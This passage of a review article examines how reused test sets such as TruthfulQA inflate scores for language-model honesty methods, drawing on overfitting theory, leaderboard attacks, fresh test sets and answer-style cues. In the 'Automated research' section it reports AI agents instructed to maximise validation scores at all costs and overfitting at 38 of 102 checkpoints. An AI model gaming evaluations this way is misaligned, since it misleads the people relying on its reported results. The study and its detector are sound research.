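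They name the tuning of settings as a prominent example of adaptive reuse, but the simple bound still covers much of it. Suppose a developer searches a fixed grid of 50 settings and uses each score to choose which one to try next. The simple bound covers all 50, whatever the order, because they were fixed in advance. The same is true of choosing among DoLa's two to four groups of layers and of searching a fixed range of steering strengths. The simple bound does not cover changes that nobody had thought of before seeing the scores. Leaving out DoLa's softmax on the multiple-choice test may be one such change, and a second team's modification of a method that did well on TruthfulQA is another.

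The worst case improves if an organiser keeps the answers secret and adds a little random noise to every score before releasing it. The noise is small enough to leave the scores useful, but it hides the contribution of any single question, which makes it hard to fit later settings to particular questions. The technique comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing the individual records. Without constants and smaller factors, the results are:

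| Use of the test set | Size of the error | Questions needed for a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| k settings fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | log k |
| Choices may depend on earlier exact scores | √(k / n) | k |
| The same, with noise added to the scores | k^(1/4) / √n | √k |

Raising k from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the number of questions needed for the same accuracy by 2 in the first case, 100 in the second and 10 in the third. Noise also has limits, as Hardt (2017) notes in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, because under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method can keep even modest accuracy beyond roughly n² queries.

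Dependence on earlier scores also requires fewer extra questions when it comes in a few rounds. If ten teams each try a fixed list of settings, and each team builds on the previous team's results, the simple bound stays valid if every team gets fresh questions, which takes ten times as many questions. Dwork and colleagues describe an algorithm that has a similar data requirement but moves on to fresh data only when it detects overfitting. Dividing TruthfulQA among ten teams would hardly be practical, because each would have about 82 questions and a standard error of 5.5 pp.

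Both kinds of protection need someone to control the developers' access to the answers. So does Thresholdout, from the same research group, which checks training results against a holdout while revealing very little about it. TruthfulQA's questions and answers are public, so every team can compute its own exact scores as often as it likes.

### How to score 71% by guessing

A simple procedure shows that the worst case can really happen. Imagine 817 yes/no questions with secret answers, and an attacker who has not even read the questions. The attacker

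1. submits k sets of random answers and notes the score of each;
2. reverses every answer in any set that scored below half;
3. answers each question by a majority vote of the k sets.

A set that got 390 of the 817 questions right gets 427 right when its answers are reversed. Once the sets below half are reversed, every set scores at least half. A normally distributed score lies, on average, √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors above or below its mean. The standard error here is 1.75 pp, so the average distance is 1.4 pp, and each set has about a 51.4% chance of answering any one question correctly.

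One such set is useless, but the majority vote adds up these small advantages. Out of k votes on a question, the expected number of right ones exceeds half by 0.014k, while the standard deviation of that number is √k / 2. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage, in standard deviations, of

z = √( 2k / πn ),

which is 0.028·√k for 817 questions. With 100 sets, z is 0.28, and the normal distribution gives the majority a 61% chance of being right. With 400 sets, z is 0.56 and the chance is 71%. On new yes/no questions, the attacker would still get 50%.

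The appendix to Dwork and colleagues' first paper describes a similar attack, in which an analyst flips the signs of pure-noise variables and finds an impressive but false pattern. Blum and Hardt analyse a version that discards the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them. It is less efficient (100 random sets would yield about 58% here), but its advantage also grows as √(k/n). They simulated it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score improved steadily, while the result on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Rounding the scores doesn't stop the attack unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 3.5 percentage points for 817 questions. Papers usually report TruthfulQA scores to a tenth of a point or finer.

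The attacker could write down all 400 random sets before seeing any scores, so the simple bound applies to them. With 95% probability, none of their scores is off by more than 7.7 pp. The majority vote is the only answer set that depends on earlier scores, and its score is off by 21 pp, so one adaptive step is enough to push the error past the bound.

Ordinary tuning lacks most of what makes the attack work. The attacker sets the answer to each question separately, whereas a developer who raises ITI's strength from 15 to 20 changes many answers at once, and the model determines which ones. The attacker also combines the information from all 400 scores, while a developer usually keeps one setting and discards the rest. Finally, the attacker starts with no prior knowledge, but a developer normally has some reason to expect a method to help.

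Feldman and colleagues observe that the attack's final step resembles boosting, a standard machine learning technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. ITI similarly combines the heads whose probes did best. If someone ranked the probes on the test questions, luck could greatly inflate the combination's score on those questions. As long as the ranking uses only the half of the questions set aside for fitting, it cannot inflate the score on the other half. This is a good reason to care more about which questions were used to choose the heads than about whether the strength was 15 or 20.

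More possible answers make the attack harder. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m equally likely answers, the worst-case advantage over guessing is about √( k / (nm) ), as long as k is not too large. They also attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories. Their best attack used a good existing model's predictions to narrow down the answers, and it overfitted by about 3% after 5,000 queries. For 5,000 queries on 50,000 yes/no questions, the formula for z gives an advantage of 10 pp. They conclude that a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry out such a sophisticated attack by accident. TruthfulQA's MC1 has about five options per question on average, so it should get some of this protection, but far less than ImageNet.

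### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep a leaderboard accurate even if competitors try to exploit it. It publishes a new score only when that score beats the previous record by a set margin. Suppose the record is 60% and the margin is 2 percentage points. If a submission scores 61.5%, the leaderboard still shows 60%. A score of 62.7% sets a new record, which appears as 62% because the Ladder rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin.

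The Ladder works because it can publish only a limited number of new records. With a margin of 2 pp, it can publish at most about 50 between 0 and 100%, no matter how many submissions arrive. A list of which submissions set records, and what the records were, captures everything the competitors have learned. That list takes far fewer bits than a list of all the scores, so the counting argument gives a much smaller error bound. Blum and Hardt prove that the published record stays within about (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) of the true score of the best submission so far, whatever strategy the competitors use. The error grows only with the logarithm of k, compared with √k for exact scores.

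In the majority-vote attack, only six or seven of 400 random answer sets submitted one after another would be expected to beat all the earlier ones, even if no margin were required. The attacker learns from the Ladder which ones those were, but nothing useful about the rest. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the Ladder's error under attack was no larger than the error expected from chance in the best of k random submissions.

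They also suggest that the Ladder may explain why overfitting is often mild in practice. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether the latest version is well above the previous best, and ignores smaller differences, is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Their own data are consistent with mild overfitting. They re-scored 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, which used 3,600 items for the public score and another 8,400 for the final one. The entries did slightly better on the final items than on the public ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. This is only one competition, and Dwork and colleagues write that Kaggle's public scores often turn out to be significantly overfitted. Studies that collected fresh test sets for other benchmarks provide better evidence on how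 common such overfitting is.

For honesty methods, the explanation holds only if developers ignore small differences in score. A version of the Ladder that needs no preset margin requires a new submission to beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between them. If two versions of a method get different marks on a fifth of TruthfulQA's questions, that standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. A team that keeps a change because it raised MC1 by half a percentage point is responding to a difference that the Ladder would have hidden.

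The Ladder's formal guarantee is also weak for a test this small. For 100 submissions and 817 questions, even with the best choice of margin, it only limits the error to about 35 pp at 95% confidence. The Ladder does much better in the simulations, so the simulations and the general idea matter here, not the numerical guarantee. Hardt later built an attack that causes a large bias in the original Ladder, and proposed a "Shaky Ladder" that adds noise to resist it. The Shaky Ladder reduces the error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−2/5), which is still larger than the n^(−1/2) for settings fixed in advance. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are 10.7, 6.8 and 3.5 pp for 817 questions.

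Another weakness, which matters more for a shared benchmark, is that competitors can open several accounts, each with its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that M accounts require about M times as much data for the same accuracy. By analogy, if twenty research groups each try to beat their own previous best on TruthfulQA, together they learn much more about the test set than if they all respond only to a single shared record.

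### Benchmarks with several scores

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means, but many benchmarks report several scores, and users may weight them differently. Allouah and Duchi (September 2026) show that the Ladder's protection can fail when they do.

One of their examples scores three models on two error measures, where lower is better. The first model scores 0.1 and 0.9, the second 0.4 and 0.4, and the third 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, the second model has an average error of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the first. If only the second measure counts, the third model beats both. Each new model is the best under some weighting, so a leaderboard that serves all users has to publish something about all three. The number of models that can each in turn beat all earlier ones by a clear margin under some weighting grows exponentially with the number of measures.

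Allouah and Duchi calculate how many test questions a leaderboard needs in the worst case to keep its records accurate under every weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the requirement grows with log k, as it does for the ordinary Ladder. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the requirement jumps to order √k, as high as if competitors could ask for any score they liked. This holds even if the leaderboard reports only the approximate winner.

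To test whether this matters in practice, they simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks using stored results. Each fake submission was a "router" that sent each question to one of two real models at random. After up to 32,768 submissions (2,048 on LiveBench), the attacker built a final router by majority vote, using only the feedback the leaderboard released. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard released an overall score only when it set a new record. With multi-criteria feedback, it released a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

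They repeated each attack 250 times and measured two things. The score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the published record and the best result on held-out questions. The table shows the gap that nine out of ten runs did not exceed. A "false winner" is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap, multi-criteria | Score gap, single score | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
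|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.36 pp | 3.86 pp | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.54 pp | 7.22 pp | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.62 pp | 2.00 pp | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.93 pp | 3.48 pp | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.36 pp | 4.14 pp | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any run. The amount of feedback explains most of the difference. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw the scores of about 1,018 random routers on average with multi-criteria feedback, but only about two with single-score feedback. On HELM Lite, single-score feedback revealed almost nothing, because the random routers rarely beat the record set by the real models.

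Releasing results only for improvements above a set margin reduces false winners, but it helps less with several criteria than with a single score. When Allouah and Duchi required improvements of more than 0.5 percentage points on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score and to 66.8% with several criteria. Larger margins reduced the rate further but can also hide real progress.

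These were deliberate attacks. They used two models picked because they made different mistakes, and they took tens of thousands of submissions on three of the four benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But their results weaken one reason for optimism, because the Ladder's explanation for mild overfitting doesn't automatically extend from benchmarks with one score to those with several.

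Allouah and Duchi did not study TruthfulQA, so applying their work to it is an inference. TruthfulQA papers report up to six scores, three for free-form answers and three for multiple choice, but they usually compare methods on one score at a time and do not let readers choose arbitrary weights. Allouah and Duchi show that a leaderboard reveals much less in this case than when arbitrary weights are allowed. If each new record must beat the last by at least 5 percentage points, at most 21 submissions can set a record on one score, and at most 121 on six. The leaderboard would therefore reveal up to about six times as much with six scores as with one, and the amount would not grow exponentially with the number of scores.

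A team can also inflate its reported score more simply, by choosing which score to emphasise after seeing the results. If it tries 50 settings and reports whichever of three scores looks best, it is choosing from 150 results instead of 50. If the scores were independent and had the same standard error, this would raise the average inflation from 3.9 to 4.6 pp. The real increase is probably smaller because MC1, MC2 and MC3 all come from the same probabilities. Breaking the results down by TruthfulQA's 38 categories would be riskier, since a category has only about 21 questions on average, which gives a standard error of nearly 11 pp.

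## What fresh test sets revealed about other reused benchmarks

Developers have usually overfitted reused test sets only mildly, although severe overfitting is possible in theory. Researchers have checked this mainly by collecting new test data for heavily used benchmarks, and more recently by deliberately tuning thousands of models on test data. In that experiment, choosing the best of 30 settings on a test set about as large as TruthfulQA raised the score by a little over 1 percentage point on average. Some language models have lost far more on new questions, as much as 16 points on questions modelled on part of TruthfulQA, but developers' reuse of the old questions is only one possible reason.

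### Image benchmarks and Kaggle

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were obvious places to look for overfitting because researchers had been tuning image classifiers on them for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original process. For CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of very small images, they drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photos uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals and paid online workers to check them using nearly the same instructions.

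Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 pp on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 pp on ImageNet. If repeated tuning had caused these drops, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their designs built on years of earlier scores. In fact they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies (in %) closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

The best classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.4% on the old images to 95.5% on the new ones, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The gap between them therefore widened from 12.8 to 22.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy was 1.11. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed on either benchmark.

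A slope above 1 doesn't rule out overfitting. When old scores are close to 100%, as on CIFAR-10, a harder test spreads the classifiers' scores out again, which could mask a small amount of overfitting. But Recht and colleagues had direct evidence that the new images were harder. They built three new versions of the ImageNet test set, which differed in how often online workers had agreed that an image showed its category. In the version closest to the original, average agreement was 73%, and accuracy fell by 11.8 pp on average. In the version with the clearest images, agreement was 93% and accuracy rose by 2.1 pp. All the images had correct labels, so a seemingly minor selection rule moved the scores by about 14 pp.

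Recht and colleagues add that tuning might have inflated all the classifiers' scores by about the same amount, which their comparison could not detect. That would barely affect a ranking of classifiers, but similar inflation of an honesty method's score would exaggerate its gain over an untuned baseline.

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching new data to old because Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores during the competition and their private scores only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions, focusing on the 34 that used plain accuracy and had at least 1,000 submissions each. In all but one of the 34, private scores rose in line with public ones. Overfitting should be worst among the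 top tenth of submissions, but it was typically under 1 percentage point there.

In the four largest of these competitions, some gaps were too large for random splitting alone to explain. These were more common among the top submissions than among teams' first submissions, as expected from slight overfitting. But the biggest test sets had a million items or more, and with that much data even a trivial difference is statistically detectable.

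Among the exceptions, one competition had not split its data properly. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they came from brain recordings of only seven people, and a third had just 90 public test items. Roelofs and colleagues point out that very small test sets are noisier and easier to overfit. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports a similar pattern in more recent data from the platform, with public and private scores generally moving together but large gaps in a few competitions.

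### New questions for language models

With language models, a drop on new questions is harder to interpret, because the old questions may have leaked into the training text. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to match GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Zhang and colleagues then discarded some of the new problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

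People trying to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved on average 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier for humans.

The worst models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, but the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or none. Even overfitted models had learned skills that carried over to new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6 percentage points but still solved more than half of them.

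Leakage seems to explain part of this. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have a larger gap, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and one of the most overfitted models gave that text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that some developers may have chosen final model versions by benchmark score or collected training data that resembled the benchmark. Choosing versions by score would be adaptive overfitting in the sense used here, but GSM1k alone can't show how much it contributed.

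Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did the same kind of study on TruthfulQA. They wrote a "retro-holdout", a set of new questions meant to serve as the hidden test data that the benchmark never had. It covers only the Misconceptions category. Within that category, it covers only the questions that Lin and colleagues had not filtered with GPT-3, because the version needed to repeat the filter is no longer available.

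Haimes and colleagues recommend taking a random existing question as the pattern for each new one. They used no language model for the writing, and revised the set over several rounds, for example after noticing that the original questions resembled one another slightly more than the new ones did. They then ran four tests, and accepted the new set only if none could distinguish it from the old one at the 5% significance level:

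| Test | Result | Expected if the sets are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of three models unaffected by TruthfulQA | differed by 1.2 to 3.3 pp | no difference beyond chance |
| A classifier trained to separate new questions from old | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People picking the new question out of three | 31.3% correct in 230 attempts | 33.3% |
| Similarity in meaning among the questions | lower of two p-values 6.7% | above 5% |

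They tested 20 newer models on both sets, showing each model all the answer options and asking it to choose one. The largest drop was 16 percentage points. GPT-3.5 scored 13.1 points lower on the new questions, GPT-4 11.1 points lower and Mistral 7B 8.5 points lower. The gaps therefore extended beyond smaller open models, unlike on GSM1k.

The evidence is too weak to support Haimes and colleagues' conclusion that TruthfulQA scores are definitely inflated. The margins they report suggest that each set has fewer than 100 questions. With 75 questions per set and an accuracy of about 75%, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. A drop of 16 points would then be a little over two standard errors, and it is the largest of 20. Agreement between the models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same questions and a few unusually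 hard ones could lower every score.

Haimes and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the difficulty check. Models old enough not to have been influenced by TruthfulQA are also weak, and a weak model can do equally badly on two tests that a strong one would find very different. They compare this with a primary-school pupil sitting exams in secondary-school and university mathematics. They tried to improve the older models' performance with worked examples and better prompts, but the new questions may still have been harder for GPT-4 without this appearing in the older models' scores. They also revised the new set until it passed their tests, which makes passing weaker evidence that the two sets are comparable, and it passed the similarity test only narrowly.

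Some inflation is still likely, since leakage would produce this pattern. Haimes and colleagues also had some reason to call their matching unusually strict, because when they applied the same tests to the 50 published GSM1k problems, the classifier distinguished those problems from GSM8K's slightly but significantly better than chance.

These drops do not show that any honesty method's gain is inflated, because leakage into a model's training text also raises the baseline score. The old questions could instead understate the gain, since a model that has memorised the true answers leaves the method less to correct. Haimes and colleagues tested only ordinary models, so their results don't show whether any method's gain is inflated or understated. Their set can no longer serve as a fresh test for most current models, because parts of it have been online since January 2024.

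### Choosing the best of several versions

Once test questions are public, anyone can also train on them. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, using small models and HELM Lite, a collection of ten tests. They trained a model with 69 million parameters on the test questions from nine of them. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, while the best model on the leaderboard at the time scored 80.9%. It scored zero on the test they had left out. Training on test questions is cheating and hardly resembles tuning a steering strength, but the result shows how poorly a public benchmark can measure ability when someone fully exploits it.

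Selecting among finished models is a milder and much more common practice. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

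Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could change its rating. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can withdraw the lower score benefits from that noise. If 27 equally good versions all had 95% margins of this size, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 20 points above its true rating on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report conflicting gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

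When the versions differ, some of the improvement is real. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. Choosing the second may well have been right, even though its rating probably overstates how good it is.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this kind of inflation under controlled conditions, using eight models on each of five benchmarks. Two are recognition tasks: CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, an artificial dataset of one-dimensional signals that stand for digits. The other three are language tasks. RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical.

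For each model, they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

1. draw a training set at random and divide the leftover data equally into a validation set and a test set;
2. train the model with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed;
3. find the combination with the best validation score and the one with the best test score;
4. compare the test scores of the two.

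This required 8 × 30 × 30 = 7,200 trained models per benchmark, or 36,000 in total. The validation and test sets were the same size and came from the same data, so neither way of choosing should give a better model on average. Any difference in step 4 is therefore inflation. Fregonara and colleagues confirmed this for CIFAR-10 with the new images that Recht and colleagues collected, on which the models chosen on test data averaged 86.12% and the ones chosen on validation data averaged 86.16%.

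The table averages their results over the eight models. For comparison, the last column gives the inflation expected if all 30 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent. The best score would then be, on average, 2.04 standard errors above the true score.

| Benchmark | Test items | Average inflation | Largest for any model | Expected if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
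| RTE | 509 | 1.8 pp | 2.8 pp | 4.2 pp |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 pp | 1.6 pp | 3.7 pp |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 pp | 1.6 pp | 2.7 pp |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 pp | 0.9 pp | 1.8 pp |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 pp | 0.2 pp | 0.5 pp |

The actual inflation was between a quarter and a half of the simple estimate, partly because the combinations were not equally good. Both rules led to the same test score in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, nearly always because they picked the same combination, but in only 13% of the runs on MRPC.

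Fregonara and colleagues call the effect real but small, because it was below the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 pairs of model and benchmark. This comparison slightly understates the harm of test tuning, because the inflation always raises the score, whereas variation between runs goes in both directions and averages out over repeated experiments.

Rankings changed little when every model was tuned the same way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight models on test data, three benchmarks kept exactly the same order as under validation tuning. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places, and these pairs had been only 0.30 and 0.14 percentage points apart. But when they tuned a single model on test data and left its rivals tuned on validation data, that model overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. They also cite a 2026 audit by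 Koleiev and colleagues of leaderboards for predicting drug properties, in which one model deliberately tuned on test data climbed into the top ranks.

The main limitation is that the search was random. Each combination was independent of earlier scores, so the experiment does not measure what happens when researchers use the results to design the next version. Fregonara and colleagues expect that such a search could overfit more.

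### Automated research

AI agents now do this kind of step-by-step search, and they can try many more ideas than a human team. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used agents to investigate why such searches often cause so little overfitting. They hypothesize that successful methods have short descriptions. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final method is often a short list of familiar choices, which can encode little about the quirks of particular test items.

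In the experiments, an "explorer" agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote training code, submitted models and received their scores on hidden validation data. A second agent condensed the resulting method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the "reproducer", tried to build an equally good model from only this prompt and the training data. If it succeeded, the explorer's result could not have depended on many details of the validation data.

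Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, 32-token prompts largely preserved the explorer's performance. In one case, the explorer had designed a small language model with about 30 non-standard choices. A 16-token description was enough to match it, but results were much worse at 8 tokens. Bertran and colleagues also tried a version of the Ladder in which the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the record. The explorer did as well as it had with full scores, or better.

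Explorers then got access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. These false gains disappeared when a reproducer worked from a short prompt. Used as a detector, the procedure caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of those that were not overfitted.

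An automated search for honesty methods on TruthfulQA would be less protected against overfitting than the explorers whose validation data was hidden. TruthfulQA's true and false answers are on the web and may be in the agent's training text, so whoever runs the search would have to keep the agent from using them. TruthfulQA also has only 817 questions, while the validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 examples. For 50 attempts with yes-or-no feedback on 5,000 examples, Bertran and colleagues' guarantee limits the error to 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. With 817 questions, the limits are 5.9 and 11.6 percentage points.

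### How far this applies to honesty methods

TruthfulQA is small enough to raise the risk of overfitting, though only moderately for a paper that uses all 817 questions. The closest comparisons are MNIST-1D and MRPC, where choosing among 30 combinations inflated scores by a little over 1 pp. Many papers test on fewer questions because they use the rest for fitting. TruthFlow was tested on 409, and *Retrieval-augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (2025) reports results on the last 417. Both sets are smaller than RTE's 509 items, where the inflation averaged 1.8 pp and reached 2.8 pp for one model. A test on about 41 questions is more like the Kaggle competition with 90 public items, which Roelofs and colleagues set aside as an outlier.

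Papers such as DoLa's and TruthX's report trying only a few settings, which lowers the risk of overfitting. In Bertran and colleagues' terms, "steer 48 heads at strength 15" is a very short description, and a method that can be described this briefly should overfit little.

However, the description is short only for a reader who already knows ITI, and researchers know ITI largely because of its results on TruthfulQA. Bertran and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the reproducer's background knowledge is independent of the validation data, and it is not independent when teams build on one another's TruthfulQA results.

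TruthfulQA's answers are public, but so were the labels for CIFAR-10's test images and for the ImageNet images researchers used as a test set, and Recht and colleagues still found no sign that years of tuning had eroded progress. The bigger problem is that developers who fit truth directions have to split TruthfulQA themselves, and a mistake in the split puts test answers into the data used to fit those directions.

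The risk is greatest when a tuned method is compared with an untuned baseline. Rankings held up under test tuning in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment because all the models benefited about equally. An honesty method is usually compared with greedy decoding, which has nothing to tune, so the comparison is closer to the case of a single model tuned on test data. If ITI's gain of 13 pp on LLaMA-7B contained 1.3 pp of inflation, as on MRPC, nearly 12 pp would remain. DoLa's MC1 gain of 0.3 pp on the 65B model is smaller than the inflation that tuning alone could produce. A comparison between two methods is also unfair if a team tunes its own and runs the rival with settings copied from another paper.

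These new test sets all resemble the originals as closely as possible, so none of them would expose a benchmark-specific gain. Such a gain can be large. When Singh and colleagues, in their work on Chatbot Arena, increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data brought little benefit on other tasks.

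## Surface cues and leaked questions in TruthfulQA and HaluEval

TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in more than their truth, so a method can raise a model's score without making the model more truthful. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that 25% of the true answers in the current multiple-choice version open with a negation such as "No" or "Nothing", compared with 6% of the false ones. A method that only made a model favour negative answers would therefore raise its score on TruthfulQA and on any new questions written in the same style.

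The two-fold cross-validation that Li and colleagues used for ITI does not detect this. It only prevents the method from scoring well by memorising particular answers. If negation is more common among true answers throughout the benchmark, that pattern appears in both halves, and a direction that picks up negation will work on both.

### Answering without the question

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja published the decision tree that can in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden in January 2025. It uses two tricks, both of which require seeing all the answer options. The first eliminates any option that would make another option true as well, because only one can be correct. The second picks the odd one out.

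One TruthfulQA question is whether water can be turned into wine. The four options are that it cannot, that it can, that miracles allow it, and that Jesus did it. If either of the last two were true, the plain "yes" would be true too. Only one option can be correct, so one trick rules out both and leaves the plain "yes" and the "no". The other trick picks the odd one out, which is "no", since the other three options agree that it is possible. The tree guesses among the options left by whichever trick leaves fewer, so it picks "no", which TruthfulQA counts as true.

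Turner went through 256 questions by hand. Random guessing would get 22.4% of them right. The first trick would get 57.1%, with a guess wherever it doesn't apply, and always picking the odd one out would get 73%. Both tricks failed on only 37 questions. Reaching 79.6% would require applying the tricks perfectly, and Turner later noted that this figure may be slightly too high because of a logical error in the labelling. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied both tricks without seeing the questions. GPT-4 had scored 60% at its release, with the questions.

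These tricks cannot explain the multiple-choice gains of ITI or DoLa, because TruthfulQA's original scoring never shows the model the options together. Only a cue within a single answer, such as an opening "No", could affect those scores.

### The binary-choice version

Lin, Evans and a colleague replied with *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, which introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, so neither can be the odd one out. They picked false answers that express the misconception and, where possible, resemble the true answer in format and length.

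They also argued that models had probably not been using the shortcut. Scores on the old and new versions were very highly correlated, and nearly all models did better on the new one. If the extra options had been helping the models, removing them should have lowered scores.

This rules out heavy reliance on the tricks, but not moderate reliance, because guessing is right half the time on the new version and about 22% of the time on the old one. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions, and the tricks raise its success on the rest from 22% to 45%. It scores 78% on the old version, 9 percentage points more than it would without the tricks. On the new version, it guesses the rest and scores 80%, so its score rises even though the tricks had inflated the old one.

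The new version has its own shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the true answer from the two options without seeing the question. After training on a random half of the benchmark, it scored 83% on the other half.

Some of that 83% probably reflects knowledge. For example, one of TruthfulQA's false answers is "You grow watermelons in your stomach", which a reader can reject without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model that can use such shortcuts may not do so when it sees the question. Their result shows that true and false answers are easy to separate, but not how much of the separation comes from style.

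### Six features of the text

Namjoo and colleagues isolated style by using a classifier too simple to know anything about the world. It receives six numbers for each answer:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it uses hedging words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of those words
- how varied the vocabulary is

They applied logistic regression, a standard way of weighting such numbers, to the 790 pairs of answers in the binary-choice version. (The other 27 questions have no designated false answer.) The classifier cannot represent truth, yet it passed the usual check for overfitting. In five-fold cross-validation, with both answers to a question always in the same fold, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly.

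Most of the signal comes from negation. Without the two negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2%. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. This is partly because TruthfulQA asks about superstitions and myths, and the right answer to a question about breaking a superstitious rule is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but a cue that arises naturally can still mislead a classifier.

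Li and colleagues' best probe classified answers with 83.3% accuracy, about 33 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. If style alone can reach 68.9%, only about 14 of those points need another explanation. This comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used a larger set of reference answers, in which the cues may be weaker or stronger.

### Pruning the benchmark

Namjoo and colleagues then removed question pairs until the six features no longer gave much away. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, measures the remaining leakage by the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random true answer above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and the full benchmark has 0.715. The algorithm works as follows:

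1. Fit the classifier to all the remaining pairs.
2. For each pair, compare the true answer with the false one on every feature. Wherever the difference points the same way as in the benchmark as a whole, multiply its size by the weight that the classifier gives to that feature, and add up the results.
3. Remove the pair with the highest total, and repeat from step 1 until the AUC is 0.53 or less.
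4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUC at or below 0.53.

A pair in which the true answer is "Nothing happens" and the false one has no negation gets a high total and is removed early. Refitting after each removal matters, because removing pairs in a fixed order never brought the AUC below 0.583. The last step restored 89 pairs.

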